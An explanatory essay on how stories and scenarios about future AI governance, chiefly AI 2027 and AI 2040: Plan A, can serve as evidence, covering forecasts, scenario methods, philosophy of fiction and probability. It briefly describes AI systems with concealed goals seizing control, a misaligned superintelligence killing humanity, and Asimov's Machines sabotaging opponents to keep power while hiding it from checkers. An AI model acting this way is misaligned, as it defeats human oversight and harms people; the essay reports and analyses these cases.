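# Stories about Future AI Governance as Evidence: What They Show and How to Test Them

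## Novels, scenarios, plans and forecasts: what each one claims

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company rules and technical checks that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and who controls it. Much of the debate is about systems that nobody has built yet, so there is little direct evidence. Many writers therefore make their case by telling a story about what the leading company does this spring, how the Chinese government responds in the autumn, and what has happened to everyone by 2030. One such story, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a race to build superhuman AI. Millions of people have read it, including, according to Rodriguez and Cox, US Vice President JD Vance.

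A reader of such a story must decide how far to believe it, and the way it is told is little help, because different authors can mean different things by the same sentence. "In 2029 the United States and China sign a treaty on AI" might be an invention, a possibility to prepare for, a best guess, a proposal or a bet. These differ in what would have to happen for the author to have been wrong. By that test there are five kinds of text: the novel, the forecast and three kinds of scenario. A scenario describes, in order, one course of events that could happen, with or without a probability.

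Four technical terms recur in nearly all of these works. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI systems take over AI research and AI ability rises rapidly towards superintelligence. People disagree about how long it would last; the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, defines an extreme version in which a developer goes from automating half of its research to superintelligence in less than a month. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The hard part is finding a method that still works once humans can no longer give the system accurate feedback, which CFG calls "scalable" alignment. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example by sending inspectors into a data centre.

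### Novels and forecasts

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear arsenal. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and takes command of both countries. Later events could not prove Jones wrong, because he never asserted that any of this would happen. A reader may find the plot far-fetched, and may also come away with a worry worth having. There is no claim about the actual future to check unless the novelist makes one outside the book.

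A forecast, at the other extreme, is a claim about what will happen, with a probability and a way to tell later whether it came true. One example concerns RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems from the testing organisation METR. A score of 0 matches the solution each problem starts with, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best result in 2024 was 0.75. CFG reports that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was 1.21 on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and anyone could check that figure against the actual result when the time came.

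Even so, one result rarely refutes one forecast. Forecasters think the outcome is as likely to be above their median as below it, so a final score of 1.1 would not have shown that the forecast was wrong. A fair test uses many forecasts together. If someone gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them should happen. Forecasts are clear enough to test this way, but they leave out nearly everything a story contains. The figure of 1.21 does not cover who reaches that score, how they do it, or what anyone does about it. CFG used the same number as the 2025 value in the fastest of its own scenarios and had to write the rest itself.

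### Exploratory scenarios

A set of exploratory scenarios describes several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, so that a policymaker can ask how a policy would fare in each. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote such a set in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the method step by step.

In 2023 the team began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that are highly uncertain and matter a great deal to the future of AI. For each one it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team then checked each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that could not plausibly coexist, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five of these they judged most diverse and informative, and the narratives were written only after that vote.

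For the 2026 edition GO-Science rewrote the evidence and split one uncertainty in two, on the ground that how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are separate matters. That makes six:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and in which domains;
- distribution, or how many companies and countries can build and use the best systems;
- security, or whether AI stays controllable and how far malicious actors exploit it;
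- adoption;
- labour displacement;
- global cooperation.

Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, with the ends defined relative to the present. A 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The Slow Burn scenario, for instance, scores 1 on capability, 3 on distribution, 4 on security, 1 on adoption, 1 on displacement and 3 on cooperation. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 profiles. GO-Science wrote up five, which it grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

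| Scenario | AI ability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few firms give AI much autonomy; economic gains are small; defences hold against most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones; many countries compete; malicious use spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most work; the economy booms; allies share safety standards |
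| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces large numbers of office workers; profits flow mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race; AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

None of the five scenarios fails just because it doesn't happen. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, and it treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope. The set as a whole could still fail if one of the scenarios turned out to be incoherent, or if 2030 fell outside the range they cover, so that departments had tested their policies against the wrong futures. The second failure would be hard to establish, because many different outcomes could count as a mix of all five.

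The share of bad futures in a set can't be read as even a rough probability, because of how these teams choose their futures. GO-Science leaves UK government policy out of every scenario, because a future in which ministers have already acted can't be used to test what they should do. Its earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), deliberately contained no largely benign future, and the 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to restore some balance.

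CFG's procedure shows this more starkly. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions about AI and kept the nine that were most independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no condition with a threshold. For example, "Automated AI R&D" counts as achieved once AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine conditions yield 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten storylines. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It says it excluded this outcome because misuse matters more for planning, "not because it is unlikely". After expert review, CFG published five scenarios with two endings each in *The future of AI* (2025), arranged by how fast AI progresses and how many developers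 share the lead. CFG considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it.

### AI 2027, a predictive scenario

A predictive scenario is its authors' best guess at what will happen. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more enjoyable to read. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and they say they are not recommending anything. They add in a footnote that they hope the events in the scenario do not happen.

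Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole draft and did it again. They drew on trend extrapolation, comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and others and decide what each does next. They say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. After finishing one ending, they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way things could go.

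The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world, sets its AI systems to work on AI research, and in late 2027 finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on for fear of China, and a misaligned superintelligence kills all humans with a bioweapon, as Pethokoukis (2026) summarises it. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and rebuilds, and a committee of company and government figures ends up in charge of an obedient superintelligence. Life becomes wonderful, but the committee could use the superintelligence to stay in power permanently. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, summarised the two endings as either what Americans would see as utopia or the annihilation of everyone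 by 2030.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which makes it unclear which one is its best guess. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger TheZvi, who rates *AI 2027* as remarkably accurate so far, takes the race ending to be what its authors expected and the slowdown ending to be a demonstration that survival is possible in theory. The order of drafting supports that reading. But when the AI Futures Project looked back in 2026, it described its prediction as extinction *or* an irreversible concentration of power, which covers both endings. It is probably fairest to judge *AI 2027* on that either/or prediction and on the storyline that both endings share.

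The date in the title also needs careful reading. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page saying that, when they published, 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), and their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. The two differ when a distribution has a long tail to the right, as guesses about future inventions usually do. In an invented example, someone gives 8 percent to 2026, 18 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 12 percent to 2029, and spreads the other 47 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance passes one half only in 2029, and there is a 74 percent chance that artificial general intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027.

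Forecasters who set a scenario in 2027 but whose median estimate was later thought the events would more likely than not take longer than the scenario shows. A delay of a year or two therefore counts only mildly against them. It would count heavily against them if AI systems took over AI research and no rapid rise in ability followed, or if alignment proved easy under race conditions, because the rest of the plot depends on that rapid rise and on alignment being hard.

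### AI 2040, a prescriptive scenario

A prescriptive scenario shows what would follow if people adopted a recommended policy. The AI Futures Project released one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, fifteen months after its *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release on 9 July 2026. The launch announcement describes the scenario as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander contributed some of the prose but chose not to be a named author, partly to be free to discuss it.

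Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest short account of the plot in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s the US government realises that it cannot control AI while the race with China lasts, and in 2029 the two countries strike a deal. They take joint charge of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones (98.5 percent of them, by the project's estimate) and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two governments together raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as able as the greatest human minds, and put these systems to work on alignment under guard. Meanwhile, the economy grows so fast that a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 when it begins in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In 2040 people give AI systems the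 final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows, whereas without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that governments implement Plan A, which is "not what we actually expect to happen", and predicts the effects if they do. Because the predictions are conditional on governments adopting the plan, they can be true even if adoption is unlikely. The AI Futures Project does think it unlikely, and puts the chance at 3 to 15 percent, according to the consultancy Timewell. So *AI 2040* will not have been wrong if Washington and Beijing never sign anything. It would be wrong if they signed something close to Plan A and the deal fell apart within two years, or if the pause produced no progress on alignment. It would also be bad advice if some other plan offered better odds.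 Readers will be able to check much of *AI 2027* as time passes, but perhaps almost none of *AI 2040*, because its predictions can't be tested if nobody adopts the plan.

Alexander divides the text slightly differently. By convention, the authors make America wise and foresighted, but everyone else must behave believably and will thwart America where they have reason to. On that account, China's consent has to be plausible, but it is neither a wish nor a forecast. Alexander reports that it is among the points the authors worked hardest to justify. They argue that China would share the fear of losing control and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. A reader who doubts that reasoning is questioning the plan's feasibility, not the predicted effects of a signed deal.

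The project compares Plan A with four alternatives, which are sabotaging China's efforts (Plan B), spending America's lead on safety (Plan C), racing (Plan D) and shutting AI development down (Plan S). In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread at the launch, one of the authors explained that these shorter stories got less detail and trail off ambiguously instead of reaching a definite outcome. That Plan A has a detailed happy ending and Plan S has no ending therefore reflects where the authors spent their effort more than it reflects the merits of the plans.

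### The "optimistic forecast" objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped to criticise and improve drafts of *AI 2040*, published a critique alongside it titled "Selective Optimism". Ngo objects that the text is an "optimistic forecast", something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. Its authors start from what they expect and tilt it towards what they hope for. An event in the story could be there because the authors want it, because they have no view on it, or because they dislike it but think it realistic, and the story does not show which of these applies.

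Ngo's main example is the handover to AI systems in 2040. It might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought easiest to persuade people to aim for. Each reading implies something different about what they believe, so Ngo, who would want a much slower handover, cannot tell whether they disagree. TheZvi reports that they would also prefer a slower one, which supports Ngo's point because a reader of the story would naturally assume the opposite. Ngo adds that the amount of optimism is a political choice. If advocates of caution write a story in which the world slows down only this much, others may take that as the most that even cautious people are asking for.

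Another critic, the AI policy specialist Séb Krier, made a broader version of the charge, arguing that scenarios of this type mix descriptive, predictive and normative statements in one big story. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the project's reply, says that the project wishes it had done better here and that the blurring is an inherent difficulty of the format. It still argues that a scenario is the worst way to recommend policy except for all the others, because the usual policy paper lets its authors avoid making any real claims about the future.

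They also reply, more practically, that the labels exist outside the story. More than a dozen supplements accompany *AI 2040*. They wrote one of these, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to clear up this confusion, and Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Some of the labels are in footnotes. One footnote, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's launch post, marks a roughly 200-fold rise in world output during the 2030s as a prediction conditional on the deal. It attributes the figure to the project's economic model and notes that output would rise further without the limits that governments negotiate.

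Ngo also suggested removing every date after the deal, because the pace after that depends on things nobody can predict. TheZvi disagrees, arguing that a story must pick one path out of many and that critics would have mocked an undated one as too vague to engage with. Both have a point, but about different readers. Someone who works through the supplements can work out most of what the authors wish for and what they expect. TheZvi thinks most people who encounter Plan A will never read it and will know it only as a short summary: slow down, make a deal with China, reach superintelligence by 2040.

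The scenario is named after the last of those dates. Alexander, speaking for himself and not for the project, says that superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems of 2040 asked for until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

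## What an invented story can be evidence of

A date chosen for narrative flow, like the date of superintelligence in *AI 2040*, is not evidence of when the event will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks the same is true of nearly everything in a story. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he calls it a fallacy to draw conclusions about the world from invented events. If that is right without qualification, *AI 2027* is evidence only of what its authors imagined. Several philosophers have given reasons to qualify this view, though the qualifications support some claims much more than others.

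### Yudkowsky's argument

Someone who has seen three fast zebras can reasonably expect the fourth to be fast, because the observer's expectations had no effect on the zebras' speed. Yudkowsky contrasts the zebras with the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*. Viewers see three Borg and come to expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold too, but scriptwriters made the Borg cold and could have made them kind. A writer chooses the events in a story, so they are not a sample of anything, and adding more of them doesn't make the story better evidence.

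*Cracks in the glass*, an essay on fiction and moral learning, makes a similar point about skiing lessons. A slow-motion film of a champion shows what the champion did, which may surprise the instructor, while a cartoon the instructor draws can show only what the instructor believes champions do, or perhaps what would look good.

People who reason from films rarely believe the films are true. Yudkowsky notes that fans of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But they treat the film as a precedent, as if the war had happened on some other planet. Readers of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake. "Companies in a race ignore warnings, as OpenBrain did" seems to cite a real case. But OpenBrain does not exist, and it presses on in the race ending because Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought a company in its position would.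 Readers should weigh their reasons for thinking so, which may be good.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a more careful author would escape the problem. Part of the problem is that stories have to entertain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. An author could correct for that, but no author can write "I don't know" in the middle of a plot. Yudkowsky parodies the attempt with a hero boarding an alien ship who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

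He also thinks stories mislead people before anyone asks whether they are true. Suppose a question has 2^100 possible answers. Each "bit" of evidence halves the number, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four candidates and only two more to pick one of them. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the candidates. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has let a scriptwriter choose the candidate instead of using evidence to find it. Even a well-researched scenario carries some of this risk, because a vivid one can determine which futures people argue about.

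Yudkowsky allows one exception to his own argument. He once caught himself defending a view about brain implants by explaining that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware. The character is invented and proves nothing, but Yudkowsky grants that Vinge's decision to write him that way deserves some weight, since it might reflect Vinge's own forecast. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar inference about Ibsen, who would probably have written a different play from *An Enemy of the People* if he had not wanted to defend individual conscience against the majority.

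The value of an author's opinion as evidence depends on the author and the topic. Currie and colleagues give the example of Hilary Mantel's novels about Thomas Cromwell, which are a fairly safe source for the trial and execution of Anne Boleyn because historical novelists keep to the known major events. But the novels are an unsafe source for Boleyn's character, because Mantel claimed the right to speculate about motives.

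### What a story can add without new observations

The philosopher David Lewis thought that a story could also teach readers something its author had never observed. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) says he found it very hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar. If there could, an author could prove it by writing a sufficiently worked-out story that contained one. A story can also state an idea for which readers already have plenty of evidence that they have never put together. Once they consider the idea, they can see that it is true. The evidence then comes from their own lives, and the story only prompts them to ask the question.

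Lewis adds a warning about each of these benefits. A story's author may be mistaken, or may want to deceive. Readers may already have misleading evidence, so that they believe a falsehood as soon as someone states it. And a story can make an impossible combination look possible. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a single wound, but put it in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. A story about an AI treaty could likewise describe inspections as thorough enough to catch every cheat in one chapter and light enough for both armies to tolerate in the next.

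Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, makes a bolder comparison. She holds that experiments, thought experiments and fictions all teach by "exemplification", or offering a sample (summarised in Fehige and Stuart's 2014 *Introduction* to a journal issue on thought experiments). A red patch on a paint card is a sample of red, and someone who knows the card can recognise other red things. The Miller–Urey experiment, which made organic compounds from inorganic ones under conditions meant to resemble the early Earth, was a sample of one route by which such compounds could form. A story can offer a sample of a pattern of behaviour and remove whatever usually hides it. For example, it can let readers be sure of a fictional politician's motive, which is impossible with a real politician.

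The comparison with experiments fails in the respect most important for scenarios, because a story's author decides the result. In the Miller–Urey experiment, the chemicals determined whether organic compounds formed, and none might have formed. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, by Borstner and Todorović, also rejects Elgin's analogy between experiments and fictions.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that a thought experiment is simply an argument, and supports its conclusion exactly as well as that argument would if written out. Fehige and Stuart report that few philosophers are convinced. But Norton's view seems about right for a scenario about chip inspections. The story may help readers notice premises they already accept, as Lewis thought, but it is hard to see what further support it could give.

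Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, want governments to use stories as evidence more systematically. Their book *Storylistening* (2022) lists four uses for stories: offering new points of view on a problem, showing how groups see themselves, modelling how a system behaves, and anticipating the future. They call using a story as a model "surrogative reasoning", which means reasoning about a stand-in for the real thing. One of their examples is Asimov's *Foundation* series, about societies that must act on imperfect mathematical knowledge of the future. Another is the film *Contagion*, which helped Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary early in the Covid-19 pandemic, recognise the importance of an early vaccine strategy.

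They don't claim that a story provides scientific knowledge, and they add a condition they call "metonymic legitimacy", which requires that the story's particulars scale up to the general point. *Contagion* alone can't show that its particulars do. A film in which quarantine alone ended the epidemic might have been just as gripping, and Hancock would have drawn a different lesson from it. Judging which film is the better guide to a real epidemic requires epidemiology.

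The weakest claim a story could support is that its outcome is possible, and the philosopher Gregor Betz treats even this claim as needing justification. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, starts from systems such as the global climate, which scientists can't reliably describe even in probabilities. They can still say what might happen, but they need grounds for saying it. Much policy depends on whether they have such grounds. Jeroen Hopster, who writes on the precautionary principle, notes that scholars who agree on little else about it accept that only a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy, justifies precaution.

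"Possible" can mean that somebody has shown an outcome to be consistent with what people know, or only that nobody has ruled it out. A story by itself usually supports only the weaker claim, because its readers have simply not noticed a contradiction. The stronger claim requires somebody to check the story's steps against physics, budgets and how real institutions usually behave. Even then, a few well-checked stories may leave out futures that matter. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) lists neglecting relevant possibilities among the typical mistakes in reasoning with scenarios.

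### Currie's doubts

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie asks people who say they have learnt from fiction how they know. He does not deny, in *Book Symposium*, that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs and sometimes knowledge, but he complains that philosophers and literary theorists have made ambitious claims without looking for empirical support, and would have struggled to find it. He also worries, as Lamarque explains in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, that fiction may leave readers overconfident about their ability to understand others, because novels give them an easy certainty about what characters think that they cannot have about real people.

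This worry applies directly to stories about AI governance. An outsider can do the sums on chips and electricity. But the turning points tend to be decisions by a frightened president, party leader or chief executive, and the author supplies the motive along with the act. *Cracks in the glass* describes an "illusion of insight" that can result. Its example is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which a father finds a way to give his daughter her freedom after picturing her as a creature floating in a warm sea. The image is moving, and readers may mistake being moved for having learnt how people make such decisions. (Psychologists have run experiments on how stories affect belief, which are a separate matter.)

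Currie also rejects the idea that novels work as thought experiments. Good thought experiments isolate one precisely stated problem, whereas novels have subplots, style and a large cast. *AI 2027* falls between the two. It is plainer than a Henry James novel, but readers still have to judge a long series of technical and political events while wondering what happens next.

Boyd replies in *Learning from Fiction?* that Currie's picture of science is too tidy, and that science aims at bold, imaginative discoveries that newer ones may well displace. Boyd fairly describes where scientific ideas come from, but scientists go on to test them, and a reader who has only finished a novel has not tested the ideas in it.

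Currie and colleagues supply the example most useful to scenario writers. To learn how a plan might fail before it does, people imagine events that follow the plan and still end badly. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows American nuclear bombers attacking the Soviet Union by accident, despite the controls meant to prevent it. If the film had described those controls correctly, it would have given viewers grounds to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. Currie and colleagues report wide agreement that it got them wrong. Unlike James's sea creature, the film could be checked, because it showed a specific mechanism that people could compare with the real one.

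### Four claims a story might support

Much of the confusion about scenarios comes from mixing up four claims: that something is possible, that it could happen in a certain way, that one thing would lead to another, and that something is likely.

A story can support the claim that something is possible only if its events are consistent with one another and with what people know about the world. In *Argumentatively Evil Storytelling*, Plumer (2016) argues that a long, believable story shows more than bare logical possibility, because its events have to follow from one another and fit basic facts of human nature. He also argues that if a story is believable, and could be so only if people really behave in certain ways, then people do behave in those ways. This inference depends on readers' shared sense of human nature being mostly right. It might work for the diplomats in an AI scenario, but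 readers have no comparable sense of how a superintelligence behaves. Plumer adds that a shorter story gives readers less to test. That is a problem for Plan A if, as TheZvi expects, most people will know it only as a short summary.

The claim "this is how it could come about" requires evidence that each step in the story has a cause that works in the real world, for instance that inspectors can find a hidden data centre. The route need not be the only one, or even the most likely. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, a work in the philosophy of science, notes that one such potential explanation is usually followed by a range of others for the same event.

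A claim of the form "if A happens, B will follow" is harder to support, because A can happen in many ways and the story follows only one of them. *AI 2040* depends on such a claim. Its deal holds in the story, but readers need a reason to expect it to hold in other circumstances, such as when a new leader in Beijing or Washington has campaigned against it.

Stories are better at refuting such claims than at establishing them. Fehige and Stuart mention the standard example from philosophy, Edmund Gettier's refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The theory is meant to hold in every possible case, so one imaginable case of justified true belief that was not knowledge was enough to refute it. In the same way, one realistic path to disaster refutes the claim that a plan cannot fail, but one path to success does not prove that the plan will work. Since few planners say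 that their plan cannot fail, a failure story is more often useful for showing them which part to repair.

To claim that a story's course of events is likely, a writer needs an estimate of its probability and some idea of the alternatives. Vivid detail provides neither, and each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

### The four claims in "The Evitable Conflict"

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) shows how widely the four claims can differ. In the mid-twenty-first century, computers called the Machines plan production for the world's four regions, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small problems appear, including a steel surplus, delays on a Mexican canal, and low output at a Spanish mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

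The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines have allowed for this and are causing the errors deliberately. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being, or to let one come to harm through inaction, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer without them, so they protect their own position, and each small failure reduces the influence of one of their opponents. People no longer control their own future, which Calvin thinks is probably for the best.

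The story makes a good case that a system built to prevent harm could end up taking control from the people it protects. Anyone who must protect something, and believes that nobody else can, has a reason to stay in office, and readers can check this reasoning against what they already know. This is the kind of unnoticed evidence that Lewis had in mind. But Asimov simply assumes that a computer could plan a regional economy, and economists had been arguing since the 1920s over whether any central planner could.

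The story also describes how this could come about. No human can check the Machines' calculations, because each Machine is the product of ten rounds of design in which one artificial brain helped design a more complicated one. The Machines can therefore hide a purpose inside what looks like a minor error. Asimov had no real AI systems to study. Before taking this route seriously, a reader would need evidence from such systems on whether people lose the ability to check them as AI takes over their design, and whether the systems hide what they are doing.

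The story amounts to the claim that if people hand the economy to machines that put humanity first, they will lose control and live well. The loss of control follows from the Machines' reasoning, but people live well only because Asimov stipulates that the First Law works, which assumes away the problem now called alignment. If the Machines had a slightly mistaken idea of harm, the same handover could end horribly.

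That leaves the claim that any of this is likely, and nothing that happens in the plot bears on it.

### When the existence of a story is evidence

A story's plot is invented, but the writing of it is a real event, and that event can be evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, a story supports a hypothesis only if somebody was more likely to write it if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The strength of the support depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, and a ratio of 1 means the story is not evidence either way.

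"The Evitable Conflict" is almost no evidence of how real machines will behave. Asimov had spent years writing plots in which the laws of robotics have unexpected results, and he was about as likely to write this one whether or not real machines would ever behave like the ones in it.

A story is better evidence if its author tried hard to make it realistic and might have failed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance that people can feasibly keep control of advanced AI. Someone then tries to write a coherent story in which people keep control. If control is feasible, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If control is not feasible, the attempt still succeeds with probability 0.4, because the author may overlook the fatal obstacle.

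Suppose there are 200 such attempts, 100 in worlds where control is feasible and 100 in worlds where it is not. They produce 80 coherent stories in the first group and 40 in the second. Of the 120 successes, 80 come from worlds where control is feasible, so a reader who learns that an attempt succeeded should raise the probability that control is feasible from 50 to 67 percent. Of the 80 failures, only 20 come from worlds where control is feasible, so a reader who learns that an attempt failed should lower that probability from 50 to 25 percent.

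A failed attempt should change the reader's estimate more than a successful one, because failure is three times as common when control is infeasible as when it is feasible, while success is only twice as common when control is feasible as when it is not. This is part of the appeal of scenario scrutiny, the practice of testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. But readers benefit only if authors report their failed attempts. Suppose five authors try independently and the public learns only that at least one succeeded. With the same numbers, that happens more than 99.9 percent of the time if control is feasible and 92 percent of the time if it is not, so the reader's estimate that control is feasible should rise only from 50 percent to 52 percent.

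An author's preference for a policy has a similar effect. Suppose some authors want people to adopt the plan, so they will write a success story whatever obstacles they meet, while the others make the honest attempt described above.

| Share of authors who write a success regardless | Chance of a success story if control is feasible | Chance if it is not | Ratio | 50 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
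| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 67 percent |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 56 percent |
| Nine in ten | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 51 percent |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 percent |

A taste for drama also weakens stories of disaster as evidence. If half of all authors would write a catastrophe regardless, because catastrophes sell, then a story in which control fails appears with probability 0.6 when control is feasible and 0.8 when it is not. Such a story should lower a reader's estimate that control is feasible from 50 percent to 43 percent, whereas a failure story from an unbiased author would lower it to 25 percent. In both cases the bias weakens only the kind of story it favours. If an advocate of a plan tries to write a story in which it succeeds and admits to being unable to, the advocate's bias does not weaken that admission as evidence.

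Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they were not aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote the first ending of *AI 2027*. If that is true, that ending is some evidence of what well-informed people expect, although a reader who has already counted the trends they relied on should not count them again. The second ending is weaker evidence, because they set out to make it more hopeful.

*AI 2040* is a stronger case of the same thing. It was written to show a plan working, so the plan's success in the story should barely change a reader's confidence that it would work in reality. The passages where the plan falls short are more likely to be informative, such as the estimate that 1.5 percent of existing AI chips would stay hidden from the inspectors.

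## How to work out the probability of a detailed story

A story can't be more probable than its least probable event, and it is usually much less probable than that. The chain rule of probability gives the exact figure. For three events in order,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and a longer story adds one factor for each further event. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. A reader who finds every page convincing should still expect the story to go wrong somewhere. Many people expect the opposite and rate a detailed story as likelier than a bare one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

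Each factor has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Ignoring this can make the final probability too high or too low. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. Trump won. One result doesn't refute a forecast of 2 percent, but the method was faulty because a candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that will help in the fourth. The later factors should have been well above one half.

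The opposite mistake is to overlook that one step can make another less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington would accept half of all possible AI deals and Beijing would also accept half. If their preferences were unrelated, both would accept 25 percent of deals. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to deter Washington. If each government accepted only what the other rejected, the chance of a deal would be zero. *AI 2040* predicts that one government's willingness would make the other's more likely, because evidence that frightens one about losing control of AI should frighten the other too. Anyone combining the two governments' chances therefore has to judge how their preferences are related.

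The number of steps is also arbitrary. A critic can divide the same treaty negotiation into one step or twenty, and twenty steps at 90 percent each give a probability of 12 percent. But smaller steps should have higher chances. If the critic splits each of the ten original steps in two, the halves must average about 95 percent to keep the story's overall probability the same.

### From one path to a class of outcomes

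A tiny product does not refute a scenario, even when it is calculated correctly. Any exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a 1 in 2^100 chance of occurring, but the chance of getting at least 40 heads is 98 percent because so many sequences meet that condition.

TheZvi reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, at first thought the plan in *AI 2040* was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. He later thought he should have concluded that the problem is hard and that this is the best plan so far. TheZvi adds that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely than one with some. That is true, but it is equally true of silly scenarios, so it doesn't support any particular one. A reader needs to work from the story's single path to the probability of the class of outcomes that the story illustrates.

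Working out the probability of a detailed story means stating its outcome without the incidental detail, then asking of each event whether the outcome could have happened without it. For *AI 2027*, the outcome was later given as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the story, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in early 2027, which keeps the American company in a close race. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of such a theft, a 25 percent chance that a theft would happen in those months, and a 40 percent chance that it would then involve a coerced employee. The detailed version has a probability of 6 percent. But the plot requires only that a Chinese project be close behind. If a theft would guarantee that, and Chinese researchers would manage it half the time without one, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent.

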